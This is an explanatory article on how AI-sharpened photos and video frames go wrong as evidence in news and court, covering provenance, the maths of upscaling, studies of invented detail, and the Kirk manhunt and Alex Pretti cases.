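# AI-altered images as evidence in breaking news and in court

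## How images serve as records, and two ways they fail

Journalists, historians, police and courts use photographs and videos as evidence of events. In breaking news, the first images mostly come from bystanders' phones and from doorbell and security cameras, and many are too dark, distant or blurred to show what people want to know, such as who fired the shot or where the car went. People now run such pictures through consumer AI tools, which return a sharper version in seconds, and share the result as a clearer view of the event. Some of these altered images have reached police forces, broadcasters and the US Senate, and judges have had to decide whether juries may see similar exhibits.

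An AI tool can also make a whole picture that is not based on a recording. Synthetic media is images, video or audio that AI has made or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a genuine recording of a real person or event. How much harm synthetic media does depends on why people trusted pictures as records before. That trust depended less on how a picture looked than on what someone could find out about its history.

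### What makes a picture useful as a record

Suppose a woman at dusk films a van pulling away from a burning shop. The video file, exactly as her phone first saved it, is the source file. No later copy contains more of what the camera recorded.

Along with the picture, the phone stores metadata, which is data about the recording. According to *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, guidance for US forensic laboratories from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), metadata may include the camera's make, model and serial number, the date and time, GPS coordinates and the processing history. An examiner can often use these to reconstruct the file's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it has changed. Metadata is weak evidence on its own, though. Anyone can edit Exif, the ordinary metadata in photographs, because no digital signature protects it, as Young,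 Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report. Video metadata is weaker still. It has no standard comparable to Exif, and a person can change it without affecting how the file plays, according to SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication*.

It also matters that a known person holds the file. The woman can explain where she stood and when she started filming, and she can hand over the phone so an examiner can make test recordings on it and compare them with hers.

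Other recordings may also match hers. SWGDE warns that someone can alter a single still so well that a trained examiner misses the change, so it advises examiners to work from a series of pictures of the same subject or from video. If a doorbell camera across the road caught the same van from the other side, a forger would have had to access both files and alter them consistently.

### Copies, custody and proof

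A derivative is any copy made from the source file by editing, compressing, screen capture or enhancement, such as the screenshot that the woman's sister takes of the video. People make derivatives without noticing. Forensic Magazine's *A Real Evidence Lead or a Deepfake Fraud?* describes a trial in which a prosecutor received a video by AirDrop and passed it on by text message because the defence lawyer had no Apple device. Nobody saved the original, and the two sides worked from different copies until the case was in deliberation.

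Specialists use the word "original" loosely, so it doesn't help much here. Under the federal evidence rules in the U.S. Code (2018), any printout that accurately reflects electronic information counts as an "original" of it. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Management* (2024), a draft American standard, uses "original image" for a complete replica and "primary image" for the first recording. Even a "primary image" may be a dozen copies away from any camera, since the examples in SWGDE's *Glossary of Terms* include a picture downloaded from the internet.

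The chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it. For example, a detective signs for a phone, and then a laboratory signs for it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (2024) gives a longer example. Someone emails a video to an agency, whose server logs the date, time, file name and a hash, which is a number computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. A technician downloads a working copy, compares its hash with the first one, makes thirteen processed stills and uploads them with their own hashes. The log covers these stills, which are derivatives of the video. But it begins when the video reaches the agency, so it doesn't record what the sender, or anyone who had the video earlier, did to it. SWGDE's video guidance therefore tells examiners to check the originality of anything submitted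 through a public portal before they do other work on it.

In court, authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. In the simplest case, the person who recorded a video testifies that this is the video she took. *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2011) requires only enough evidence to support such a finding. Forensic examiners use "authentication" to mean checking whether a picture accurately represents the scene. They distinguish this from integrity, which means that a file is complete and unaltered. A matching hash establishes only integrity, since the file copied could already be a fake, or could be an unaltered camera file of a scene that actors staged.

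Reliability is whether a method can be trusted to produce correct results. If a program turns a smear on the back of a van into a legible number plate, a lawyer may prove that the picture came from that program, but the plate number may still be wrong. American courts have separate tests for authentication and reliability.

### Why a crisis weakens all of this

The first pictures of a shooting or an air strike are often the least clear, because the people nearest to it were running and the others were filming from far away at full zoom. Demand for detail is highest in the same hours, when police want to see a suspect's face and reporters want to know which side fired. Someone with a useful video may not know that anyone is looking for it.

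Copies circulate in the meantime, and they lose their metadata on the way. In 2019 tests by the IPTC, which maintains a standard for photo metadata, Facebook removed all Exif fields except a few about rights (*What does Facebook do with your photo metadata?*). The marks that AI tools put into their output are often lost too. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, downloaded the posts where they could, and found that the platforms had stripped most of those signs. The signs that remained were mainly ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. So a viewer tends to lose both the mark that would have exposed an AI picture and the time and place that would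 have backed up a real one.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, propose a measure called durability, which is the probability that a signal a checker could read beforehand will still be readable after the crops, recompressions and reposts the file is likely to undergo. If a signal had a 90% chance of surviving each repost, independently of the others, about 73% of files would still carry it after three reposts and about 35% after ten.

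Officials, reporters and the public also see the same feeds, which makes agreement between recordings a less reliable test. Ten posts of the van may all be copies of one screenshot. A broadcaster airs a picture because everyone is sharing it, an official reposts it because a broadcaster aired it, and viewers take each as confirmation of the other. Jia and colleagues make independence one of their four principles for trustworthy evidence for roughly this reason, since signals that share a weakness can fail together. This copying also causes problems later in court. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a guide to online investigations from the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, warns that prosecutors must typically establish both the authenticity and the chain of custody of online material before a court will admit it.

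### Two failures, and a case between them

Two things can then go wrong: people accept an altered image as genuine, or they reject a genuine image as fake.

Ordinary people can mistake fake images for real ones. Jia and colleagues cite research in which people did little better than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, and sometimes judged the artificial faces more trustworthy. Those faces came from an older kind of generator, so the task has probably become harder. Fakes can also be accepted outside a crisis. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of AI-made legal evidence, mentions customers who allegedly sent in AI-altered photographs of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, while the platforms judging the claims could not tell whether AI had made the pictures. Warning labels would help if platforms applied them consistently. In a sample of posts on subjects such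 as war, floods and politics, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes, and that these deepfakes had reached a median of 160,000 views.

People embarrassed by a genuine image benefit when others reject it, and the existence of fakes makes their denials plausible. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Viewers can also reject a genuine image when nobody is lying. A careful viewer has decent reasons to doubt a grainy clip with no metadata and no named source, even though it may be real. Technical signals sometimes mislead viewers too. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone plants or changes these signals to make an authentic photograph appear synthetic, or a synthetic one authentic.

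A simple rule against one error tends to produce the other. A newsroom that published only pictures with intact metadata would reject most of what reaches it through social media, including most of the genuine footage. If it dropped the rule, it would let in the sharpened screenshots. Jia and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A score from detection software may be enough to decide which pictures to examine first, but it is far too weak to support a public accusation.

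Many of the images at issue in breaking news fit neither description well. They record real events, but someone has edited them to improve them, without meaning to deceive. Raising the contrast, for example, is clarification, which makes recorded information easier to see without adding any. In generative enhancement, an AI model fills in detail that the camera did not record. A user may well not know which of the two has happened, and the word "enhancement" can refer to either, since SWGDE's glossary defines image enhancement as any process intended to improve how an image looks. Journalists make such edits too. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* concerns a reporter's picture of a campaign event.

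An edit made with good intentions can still count as manipulation. SWGDE's image guidance defines manipulation as an alteration that leads to misrepresentation or erroneous interpretation, whatever the motive. The European Commission took a similar approach in its July 2026 guidelines on AI transparency, which Rijsbosch and colleagues used for their audit. Under those guidelines, an image can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive. The guidelines treat cropping, colour adjustment, compression and rescaling as standard edits, and inserting objects or modifying faces as changes to the substance of a picture. AI sharpening is hard to classify this way because a user who asks for a standard edit may get a change of substance.

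Jia and colleagues' solution is probably the most useful. They treat a picture as synthetic for a given question only if an AI operation materially changed what the question is about, rather than classifying the whole picture as synthetic or not. An AI-sharpened frame of the van may still be fair evidence that a white van left the street, but almost no evidence of its number plate.

### The route from recording to trial

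An image usually picks up its problems gradually, over several hands. In the case of the van the route might run like this:

1. **Recording.** The woman's phone writes the source file, with its metadata, and she is the only person who has it.
2. **Upload.** She posts the video. The platform compresses it and strips most of the metadata, so that everyone else sees a derivative.
3. **Alteration.** A stranger captures one frame and asks an AI tool to make the number plate legible. He may say so in the caption.
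4. **Reposting.** Other people copy the picture without the caption. Soon several versions are in circulation, and few of the people sharing them have seen the video.
5. **Adoption by an institution.** A broadcaster airs the picture, a police force puts it in an appeal, or a politician holds it up in a debate. Viewers now trust it on the strength of the institution's name.
6. **Use in an investigation or trial.** A detective shows it to a witness, or a lawyer offers it as an exhibit, and somebody has to work back to the phone.

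Tracing an image's history later is much harder than checking it at the time. As Jia and colleagues put it, two people can look at the same pixels and reach different assessments when only one of them can validate the image's history. At the fourth step, anyone who knew of the woman's post could still compare the sharpened frame with it. By the sixth step, she may have deleted the post and replaced her phone.

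A police analyst or a party's own expert may also alter an image years after the event, by enhancing a frame when the case is already heading for trial. This alteration is easier to check if the agency has kept the file it received, because an examiner can compare the two versions.

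## What AI enhancement does to a blurred image

When someone asks an AI tool to make a van's number plate legible, the tool turns a small, smeared patch of pixels into a larger, sharper one. How much anyone should trust the sharper plate depends on where the added detail came from.

### Why no program can compute the lost detail

Engineers usually describe a degraded picture with a short equation:

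y = D(Bx) + n

Here x is the scene in full detail and y is the picture the camera saved. B is the blur from the lens, bad focus or movement. D is downsampling, in which each pixel on the sensor collects the light from a small area and records it as a single number. n is noise, the random error in each measurement. Enhancement means working backwards from y to x.

Downsampling alone makes it impossible, in general, to recover the original detail. Suppose one pixel has a value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and is the average of four points in the scene. Those points could all have been 100, a patch of plain grey, or they could have been 40, 160, 40 and 160, a pattern of stripes. About 8.75 million combinations of four whole numbers on that scale average exactly 100, and the camera would save the same value for all of them.

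Suppose a tool enlarges a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128. In each colour channel, the camera measured 256 values and the tool has to output 16,384. Each measured value fixes only the average of a block of 64 output pixels, so over 98% of the output depends on assumptions. Much of it can still be accurate. Neighbouring points on a cheek have much the same brightness, so a tool that assumes smoothness will get most of the cheek right. Assumptions are riskiest where the scene changes abruptly, as at the edge of an eyelid or the stroke that separates an 8 from a B, and people usually enhance a picture to see those details.

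Blur can be partly reversed by arithmetic if someone knows precisely how the lens smeared the light. But blur reduces the contrast of fine patterns. If it has cut the contrast of fine stripes to a hundredth, restoring them means multiplying by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100. Compression, which this calculation doesn't account for, discards still more detail.

So a tool has to choose among the scenes that fit. Bayes' rule shows what the choice rests on:

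p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The factor p(y | x) is how well a scene x explains the saved picture y, and p(x) is how likely such a scene was in the first place. Plain grey and stripes explain the value 100 equally well, so the choice between them depends on p(x), which comes from outside the recording. In an AI tool, it comes from the training images. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) states formally that, given y, the tool's output is statistically independent of the true scene. Running a second tool over the same frame therefore adds no evidence about the event. If the two tools agree, that may be because they were trained on similar pictures.

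### Four kinds of tool

A contrast control spreads the saved pixel values over a wider range by one rule. Interpolation enlarges a picture by calculating new pixels between the old ones. The nearest-neighbour method copies the closest recorded value, the bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four surrounding values, and the bicubic method uses sixteen. Halfway between recorded pixels of 40 and 160, for example, the bilinear method gives 100. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's legal article on enhanced video, stresses that fixed formulas determine these values without drawing on any other pictures. The result is usually still blurred. A strong contrast setting can mislead in modest ways, by making noise and compression blocks look like edges or by turning dark greys solid black so that recorded detail disappears.

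**Combining video frames.** A video contains more information than a single image because the camera measured the scene many times. Averaging five aligned frames cuts random noise by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. Small movements between frames can also help recover detail. Suppose each pixel records the average brightness of two neighboring points in the scene. A row of four points at 100, 100, 100, 100 gives two pixels of 100, and so does a row at 40, 160, 160, 40. If the camera then shifts by one point, a pixel covers the middle pair and records 100 for the first row but 160 for the second, which distinguishes them. A shift doesn't always help, since stripes at 40, 160, 40, 160 still give 100 afterward.

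Combining several video frames can add measurements that a single frame lacks. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Krishnan and Krishnan, 2026) describes a program for reading French number plates as narrow as 12 pixels. It picks the sharpest of ten frames, aligns others to it and averages them, then passes the result to an AI upscaler. Averaging fails when the alignment is wrong, or when the plate turns or passes behind a post, because the average then mixes different things and produces ghost edges. Video compression also reduces the benefit because it stores many frames partly as copies of their neighbours, so ten frames may hold far fewer than ten separate measurements.

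Developers train learned upscalers on pairs of sharp pictures and degraded copies until the model can predict the sharp version from the degraded one. Topaz Video AI, a commercial example, adds pixels to a photograph or video, and its model predicts their values from patterns in the training material. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case that Resch describes, a forensic analyst testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, adding some information and removing some. The point about information is stronger than the point about pixel count, because bicubic enlargement by four in each direction also produces 16 pixels for every recorded one.

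Learned upscalers fail by drawing sharp edges in the wrong places. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on Brazilian plates in which upscaling turned a W into a K, and a B into an R or an H. According to Resch, a tattoo or logo in a video may change shape from one frame to the next because the model predicts it anew each time.

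Chatbots and image editors take the picture together with a written instruction and generate a whole new picture guided by both. Nothing in the process guarantees that the new picture would match the old one if someone blurred and shrank it again, so the tool can change parts that were already clear. *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, from PolitiFact, reports that when users asked the chatbot Grok to enhance an FBI image during the manhunt for Charlie Kirk's killer, it changed the man's face, shirt and sunglasses. In *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, Thompson laid an enhanced still of the struggle over the blurred original and found that it showed an officer without a head and a crisp wedding band that the AI had invented.

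Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, tested one such editor more systematically. They ran 35 degraded pictures through it with twelve prompts and counted severe changes, such as an inserted object or a badly distorted shape. Prompts that only asked for a better picture averaged two severe changes across the 35 pictures, or about one picture in eighteen. Prompts that also told the model to preserve the original content averaged 0.5, or one in seventy. Someone who types "make this clearer" during a manhunt hasn't asked the model to preserve anything. The count leaves out subtle changes, so it probably wouldn't include a slightly different nose.

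On two of three standard measures of closeness to the original, the editor beat all four AI restorers that Sun and colleagues compared it with. Quality scores differed significantly between repeat runs in only 2 of 24 statistical tests, which is about what chance would produce. But images with the same quality score can have different content, and on difficult inputs repeat runs sometimes changed an object's colour or structure.

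### Why looking real is poor evidence

Suppose a blurred pixel is consistent with two equally likely values for one point in the scene, 40 and 160. A tool that fills in the average, 100, is off by 60 every time, for a mean squared error of 3,600, and produces a grey that neither possible scene contains. A tool that picks 40 or 160 at random always produces a realistic value, but it is exactly right half the time and off by 120 the other half. Its mean squared error is 7,200, twice as high, and nothing in its output shows when it is wrong.

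Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this. They call the average difference between the restored picture and the true one distortion. Realism they define by the distance between two probability distributions, that of the tool's outputs and that of natural images. If the distance is zero, no observer can do better than a coin toss at telling the outputs from real photographs. The best realism available at a given level of distortion is then

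P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

where X is the true picture, X̂ the restored one, Δ the measure of difference and d the distance between the distributions. P(D) can only fall or stay level as the permitted distortion D rises. A tool that has reached this limit can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate, and the result holds for any measure of accuracy. Blau and Michaeli also point out how little realism guarantees: a program that ignored its input and returned random photographs would score perfectly on it.

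Cohen and colleagues later proved a related result about uncertainty, which they measure by how widely a tool's errors spread. A tool whose output is perfectly realistic must have at least twice the uncertainty that the degradation itself creates.

Both results are theoretical and concern averages, so they don't show that a particular sharpened frame is wrong. A badly designed tool may be far enough from the limit to improve in both accuracy and realism, and when a picture has lost almost no information, there is almost no tradeoff between the two. But the results do undercut the natural inference that an enhanced face must be close to the truth because it looks so much like a photograph.

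An early public example came from PULSE, a research tool that a group at Duke University released in 2020. It searched the output of an AI face generator for a sharp face that, when shrunk, matched the user's low-resolution picture. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man. PULSE is long out of date, but the example still shows that a sharp face can match the input and look like a different person. Different faces can shrink to the same pixelated image, just as stripes can average to a value of 100.

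### How often the added detail is wrong

Small text is a good test, since a reading is either right or wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, took 847 real pairs of low- and high-resolution photographs, enlarged the low-resolution ones with a range of tools, and had a text-reading program read the results. They report precision, the share of readings that were correct, and recall, the share of the real text that the program read correctly. These figures convert into counts for every 100 pieces of text in the scenes:

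| Tool | Read correctly | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 22 | 10 |
| Swin2SR (learned, not generative) | 31 | 17 |
| PASD (generative) | 40 | 27 |
| TeReDiff (generative, built for text) | 42 | 37 |
| SUPIR (generative) | 37 | 45 |
| TeReDiff with Hu and colleagues' correction | 42 | 17 |

The generative tools made more text readable, but they also produced far more wrong readings, and with SUPIR more readings were wrong than right. In the last row, a detector looks for text that the upscaler is probably inventing and steers the output back towards a plain, blurrier enlargement. This removes more than half of the wrong readings and almost none of the correct ones, so much of the harm comes from sharpening everything indiscriminately. The correction works less well on the smallest text, where only 36.5% of readings were right even with it.

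Hu and colleagues also ran PASD on a much larger set of artificially degraded pictures, and 77% of 271,226 text regions came out wrong or unreadable. That percentage overstates how often the output would be misleading as evidence, because it includes text that stayed illegible.

Nascimento and colleagues tested upscaling on number plates, using footage from a Brazilian road that included both distant, poor frames and close, clear frames of the same plate. A plate-reading program got all seven characters right in 2.2% of the raw distant images, in 29.9% after the best upscalers had enlarged one image, and in 42.3% when it took a vote across five enlarged images. On the close frames it got 85.2% right. Upscaling therefore helped a great deal, but the program still misread at least one character on most plates. The results also depended on the camera setting. The five-image method read 23.5%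 of plates filmed at 1280 by 960 and 61.4% of those filmed at 1920 by 1080.

A year later, many of the same researchers ran a competition, described in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026), that gave entrants five distant frames of each of 3,000 vehicles. The winner read 82.13% of the plates completely, while the average entry managed 61.3%. The strongest entries all combined information from the five frames. The third-placed team reached 80.17% without any upscaling, by training its program to read the blurred frames directly, so those frames already held the information needed to read most of the plates. Part of the gain from upscaling in the earlier study therefore probably reflects a reader that was unsuited to blurred input.

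These programs are not good at flagging their own mistakes, however. The winning entry's average confidence was only 6.67 percentage points higher for its correct readings than for its wrong ones. Krishnan and Krishnan's program does leave doubtful characters blank. In their competition a correct character earned two points, a wrong one lost one and a blank scored nothing, so a guess with probability p of being right was worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average. That is positive only if p is above a third, so the program leaves a blank below that threshold. In a criminal investigation a wrong letter may do much more harm. If it did nine times as much harm as a correct letter did good, the threshold would be 90%. An upscaler has no equivalent of a blank, because it draws some character in every position.

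The evidence on faces is more divided. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built computerised line-ups from a set of 491,414 photographs. Each line-up contained a second photograph of the person sought and the five most similar-looking photographs. One recognition model, ArcFace, ranked the right person first in 89.5% of line-ups. When they used AI to turn the faces in the line-ups towards the camera and restore their detail, the rate dropped to 77.8%. It rose to 92.8% when they treated only the line-ups that a separate program had picked out as likely to fail. These figures don't apply directly to a sharpened still of a suspect, because the treatment also rotates heads and was applied to the line-up rather than to the photograph of the person sought. Still, restoration destroyed useful information about identity in many pictures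 that were fine to begin with.

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports instead that enhancement raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points. But the study used artificially degraded photographs, and it recommends that future work use authentic forensic images. Its result may not hold for those images. In the plate research, one upscaler that reached 93.9% on artificially degraded plates managed only 19.6% on Nascimento and colleagues' real ones. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a face restorer, acknowledges that no method, including its own, preserves identity perfectly, and that a restored face could mislead anyone trying to recognise the person. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that tuning an upscaler for the usual image-quality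 scores can distort identity.

Those scores are generally a weak guide to invented detail. In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) had 200 people compare 540 pictures upscaled by six generative tools with the true originals and rate how much each tool had invented or altered. None of the existing quality and similarity measures they tried had a rank correlation with the ratings above 0.282, and SSIM, one of the most common, had a correlation of 0.010. Invented detail is even harder for viewers to judge without the original. When Sun and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the overall quality of restored pictures, the image editor came first, and the raters seldom marked it down for altered colours or backgrounds.

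### When the camera adds the detail

The discussion so far has treated the source file as a reliable reference, since someone can go back to what the phone saved however much invented detail a later copy contains. That assumption is weakening, because phones do a good deal of processing before they save an image. Much of this processing is harmless for evidence, such as merging a rapid burst of frames to reduce noise, which is the frame-combining method described above. Other processing uses a trained model.

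In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a monitor and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The photograph showed crater detail that the blurred picture lacked. Samsung explained that its camera software recognises the moon and enhances its detail with AI. Two years later Google's Pixel 10 Pro went further and applied a generative model to photographs taken at the far end of its zoom range. Shortly before, *Hallucination Score* (2025), by a team from the University of Waterloo and Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, had argued that generative upscalers could not yet be trusted for zoom on phones, since they can change text completely or turn one person's face into another's.

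That team always counts detail as invented if it could not plausibly have produced the low-resolution picture. Other detail that differs from the true scene counts only to the extent that a viewer would notice something odd about it. This definition is sensible for a phone maker improving holiday photographs, but it suits courts less well because the dangerous errors in evidence are the ones nobody notices.

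If the woman had taken a still of the van at full zoom on a phone of this kind, the plate might contain invented strokes in the first file the phone saved. Her account of where she stood would be true, the file's hash would match at every step, and no earlier, cleaner copy would exist unless the phone had also saved one. An examiner could still estimate the risk by photographing a known plate with the same phone at the same distance and checking how often its characters came out wrong.

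### Where clarification ends

Clarification and generative enhancement are easy to tell apart in extreme cases, such as a contrast adjustment and the new face Grok gave the man in the FBI image. In less obvious cases, neither the number of added pixels nor the use of AI is enough to distinguish them. Bicubic interpolation adds pixels without generating new detail, and a neural network might only estimate how far each video frame has shifted, with ordinary averaging producing the picture.

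A better test is whether the output would change if the tool had learned from different pictures. Interpolation and frame averaging pass because they don't learn from pictures. Every learned upscaler fails to some degree, and the degree matters. Swin2SR, from the table, is a borderline case. Its output looks softer because it tends towards an average of the possible scenes instead of picking one, and Hu and colleagues use a similar model as their safe reference for doubtful text. But Swin2SR led to 17 wrong readings, compared with 10 for bicubic interpolation, so treating it as generative enhancement is reasonable when the dispute is about a number plate.

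Hu and colleagues' corrected upscaler leaves some doubtful text blurred and redraws everything else, so it is more accurate than most of its rivals but still generative. A viewer can't tell from the finished picture which clear letters are supported by the original image and which are doubtful ones the detector missed.

The last step in Krishnan and Krishnan's program applies a rule about French plates, which never use the letters I, O or U. Where the program reads an O in a letter position, it changes it to a D. The D comes from the rule and not from the pixels, but the rule is public and the correction is often likely to be right. A police analyst might make the same correction by hand. Anyone can check this inference if a report gives the D and the rule beside the blurred frame. But if a tool drew the D onto the plate, viewers would take it for something the camera had recorded.

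## How enhanced images spread in breaking news

After two killings in the United States, four months apart, pictures that strangers had sharpened reached a police force, a television network and the Senate. In the first case, the police were looking for an unknown man and had only poor pictures of him. In the second, bystanders had filmed the killing from several sides, and people argued about what the videos showed.

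### The manhunt after Charlie Kirk's killing

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing activist, at an event at Utah Valley University in Orem. The next morning the FBI published two blurred security-camera pictures and asked the public to help identify a "person of interest". *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025), a fact-check by the German broadcaster DW, counts six pictures published before the arrest, only one of which showed the man's face from the front, under a cap and behind sunglasses.

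X users soon replied to the FBI with sharper versions of its pictures, some made with Grok, X's chatbot, and some with ChatGPT. In an article reposted by mbgsec (2025), the technology site The Verge noted that such pictures are also a good way to get likes, and doubted that any of them was more helpful than the FBI's own.

Officials also used the word "enhanced." An Associated Press report in the Salina Post (2025) mentions "new and enhanced photos" among the material investigators released that Thursday. By that evening, a picture of the suspect labeled "enhanced" could have come from the police or from Grok.

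The AI versions changed details that could help people recognise the man, and they differed from one another. *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, from the Utah television station FOX 13 News, pointed out an added watch on his left wrist and black shoelaces that look white in the FBI's photograph. DW found a meaningless symbol on his cap and a person in black trousers behind him, where the real frame has someone in a light shirt coming down the stairs in front. In the version that PolitiFact examined, his sunglasses had changed shape, and the flag on his shirt, which seems to have had an eagle on it, had become a white patch of random shapes. *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods* (Atkinson, 2025), from the Australian news agency AAP, reported changes to his nose and lips. CBS News saw one version in which he looked much older than the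 22-year-old suspect whom police later arrested. When a user asked Grok for better quality, it returned an image of a man who looked like Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these pictures on its Facebook page that Thursday and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect" than others in the media. The picture had a Grok watermark. Facebook users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The office then added a disclaimer that the picture "appears to be an AI enhanced photo" and that AI may distort glasses and shirt designs and make skin look waxy. When a commenter asked why the post was still up, the office replied that government agencies were "highly discouraged" from deleting posts. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who heads the Center on Police and AI, told FOX 13 News that the office probably had an obligation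 to delete it. A police force ought to keep a record of what it has told the public, but the office could have taken the picture down and kept a copy. The disclaimer also did not help people who had already saved the image.

Some of the fakes carried FOX 13's watermark, presumably because a user had given the AI tool a picture from the station's coverage. Anyone who checked the watermark for a source would have found a real newsroom that had no part in making the image.

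An X account called ProjectConstitu also posted a sharp video of the suspect on 11 September, under a "breaking" headline about the FBI and above the bureau's real tip line. In *FBI Did NOT Release This High-Resolution Video of Person Sought*, a fact-check for Lead Stories, Miller (2025) found that the video showed the man with an invented shirt design and a rounder face and shoulders. He seems to be wearing trainers in the real footage, but the video had the sound of boots or hard shoes. The post's text didn't mention AI, but in comments under it the account admitted that "the video is AI but the Pics aren't", said it had used Grok and maintained that the video helped to enhance the pictures. CBS News describes an AI video, possibly the same one, that an account with more than two million followers posted and other users reposted thousands of times.

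On Friday 12 September officials announced the arrest of Tyler Robinson and released his mugshot. By then many people believed that the altered pictures, which others had made to help catch the suspect, came from the FBI. One TikTok user compared the mouth, chin, nose and lips in an altered picture with those in the mugshot and concluded that they showed two different people. The faces differed because Grok had generated a different person's face. DW found many people citing such differences to claim that the FBI had the wrong man, and by 18 September Atkinson was correcting the same claim on Facebook in Australia.

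### Alex Pretti: the sharpened frame

On Saturday 24 January 2026 federal immigration agents killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security called the shooting self-defence. The New York Times' *False Posts and Altered Images Distort Views of Minnesota Shooting* (2026) describes what authenticated video shows. Pretti, who had a permit to carry a gun, is holding a phone when he steps in front of a woman whom an agent is pepper-spraying. Agents restrain him. One takes away his pistol, which he hasn't drawn, and another then shoots him repeatedly in the back.

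Two easily confused AI-altered pictures of Pretti became national news within days: a frame from a video of the struggle and a portrait from his workplace.

The frame came from a video that Thompson of Lead Stories attributes to a woman in a pink coat. At 1 minute 3 seconds, the video shows a dark, very blurred view of the moment before the shots. Someone captured that frame and ran it through Gemini, Google's AI tool. The result could pass for a press photograph of Pretti on his knees, with officers around him and a pistol pointed at his head, except that one of the officers has no head.

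A Facebook user posted an AI-enhanced image of the Minneapolis shooting on 25 January with the caption "It's on video and here is a freeze frame". The image spread rapidly across Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads, where it stood out because it was sharper than the grainy real footage, according to *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* (Roley, 2026), a fact-check for the French news agency AFP. *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that it was shared thousands of times.

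People on opposite sides used the same picture. Some shared it to condemn the agents, and one proposed it for the cover of Time. Others took it as proof that Pretti had been pulling out a weapon. The tool had filled in other details, but the disputed object in his hand was still blurred, as Roley points out. Retired general Raymond "Tony" Thomas posted the picture without a caption in reply to statements by the White House official Stephen Miller and Attorney General Pam Bondi, so it was unclear whether he was backing or rebutting them. Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, shared it as a "deeply troubling image". When someone told her that AI had made it, she answered that words matter, "like the difference between photo and image".

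Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed the sharpened frame on the Senate floor on Wednesday 28 January, during a speech about the killing of Alex Pretti. He warned that he was about to show "a photo of that scene", which he thought necessary to appreciate the horror of the moment, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. In the same speech he accused the Trump administration of telling Americans not to believe their eyes. His press release, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*, quotes that line prominently. On Thursday he posted the speech on X, where users noticed the picture and demanded an apology. On Friday his spokesperson told AFP that the photo "had been widely circulated online", that staff hadn't realised until afterwards that it "had been slightly edited",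 and that they regretted the mistake. The AFP report, carried in The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026), also mentions that an agent in the image has no head.

"Slightly edited" understates the changes to a picture in which an agent's head is missing. Genuine video does show Pretti going down beside an agent who is holding a handgun, which is most of what Durbin wanted senators to see. Like the sharpened frame of the van, the altered picture was fair evidence of the general scene but worthless on the disputed detail of what Pretti had in his hand. Durbin's mistake made it easy for his opponents to talk about the picture instead of the shooting. *'Photo tells the story'* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, put the headless agent in its headline and reminded readers that the senator had been criticising the administration for its scepticism.

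### Alex Pretti: the retouched portrait

Pretti's official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he worked, was circulating as a poor-quality photograph of the original. Somebody, probably an ordinary internet user, put it through a generative model to get a cleaner version. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* reports that the new version gave him broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose, and turned the embroidered lettering on his scrubs into gibberish. PetaPixel attributes the flattering changes to AI models' tendency to make people better-looking. That may be right, but without the prompt nobody can rule out that the user asked for those changes.

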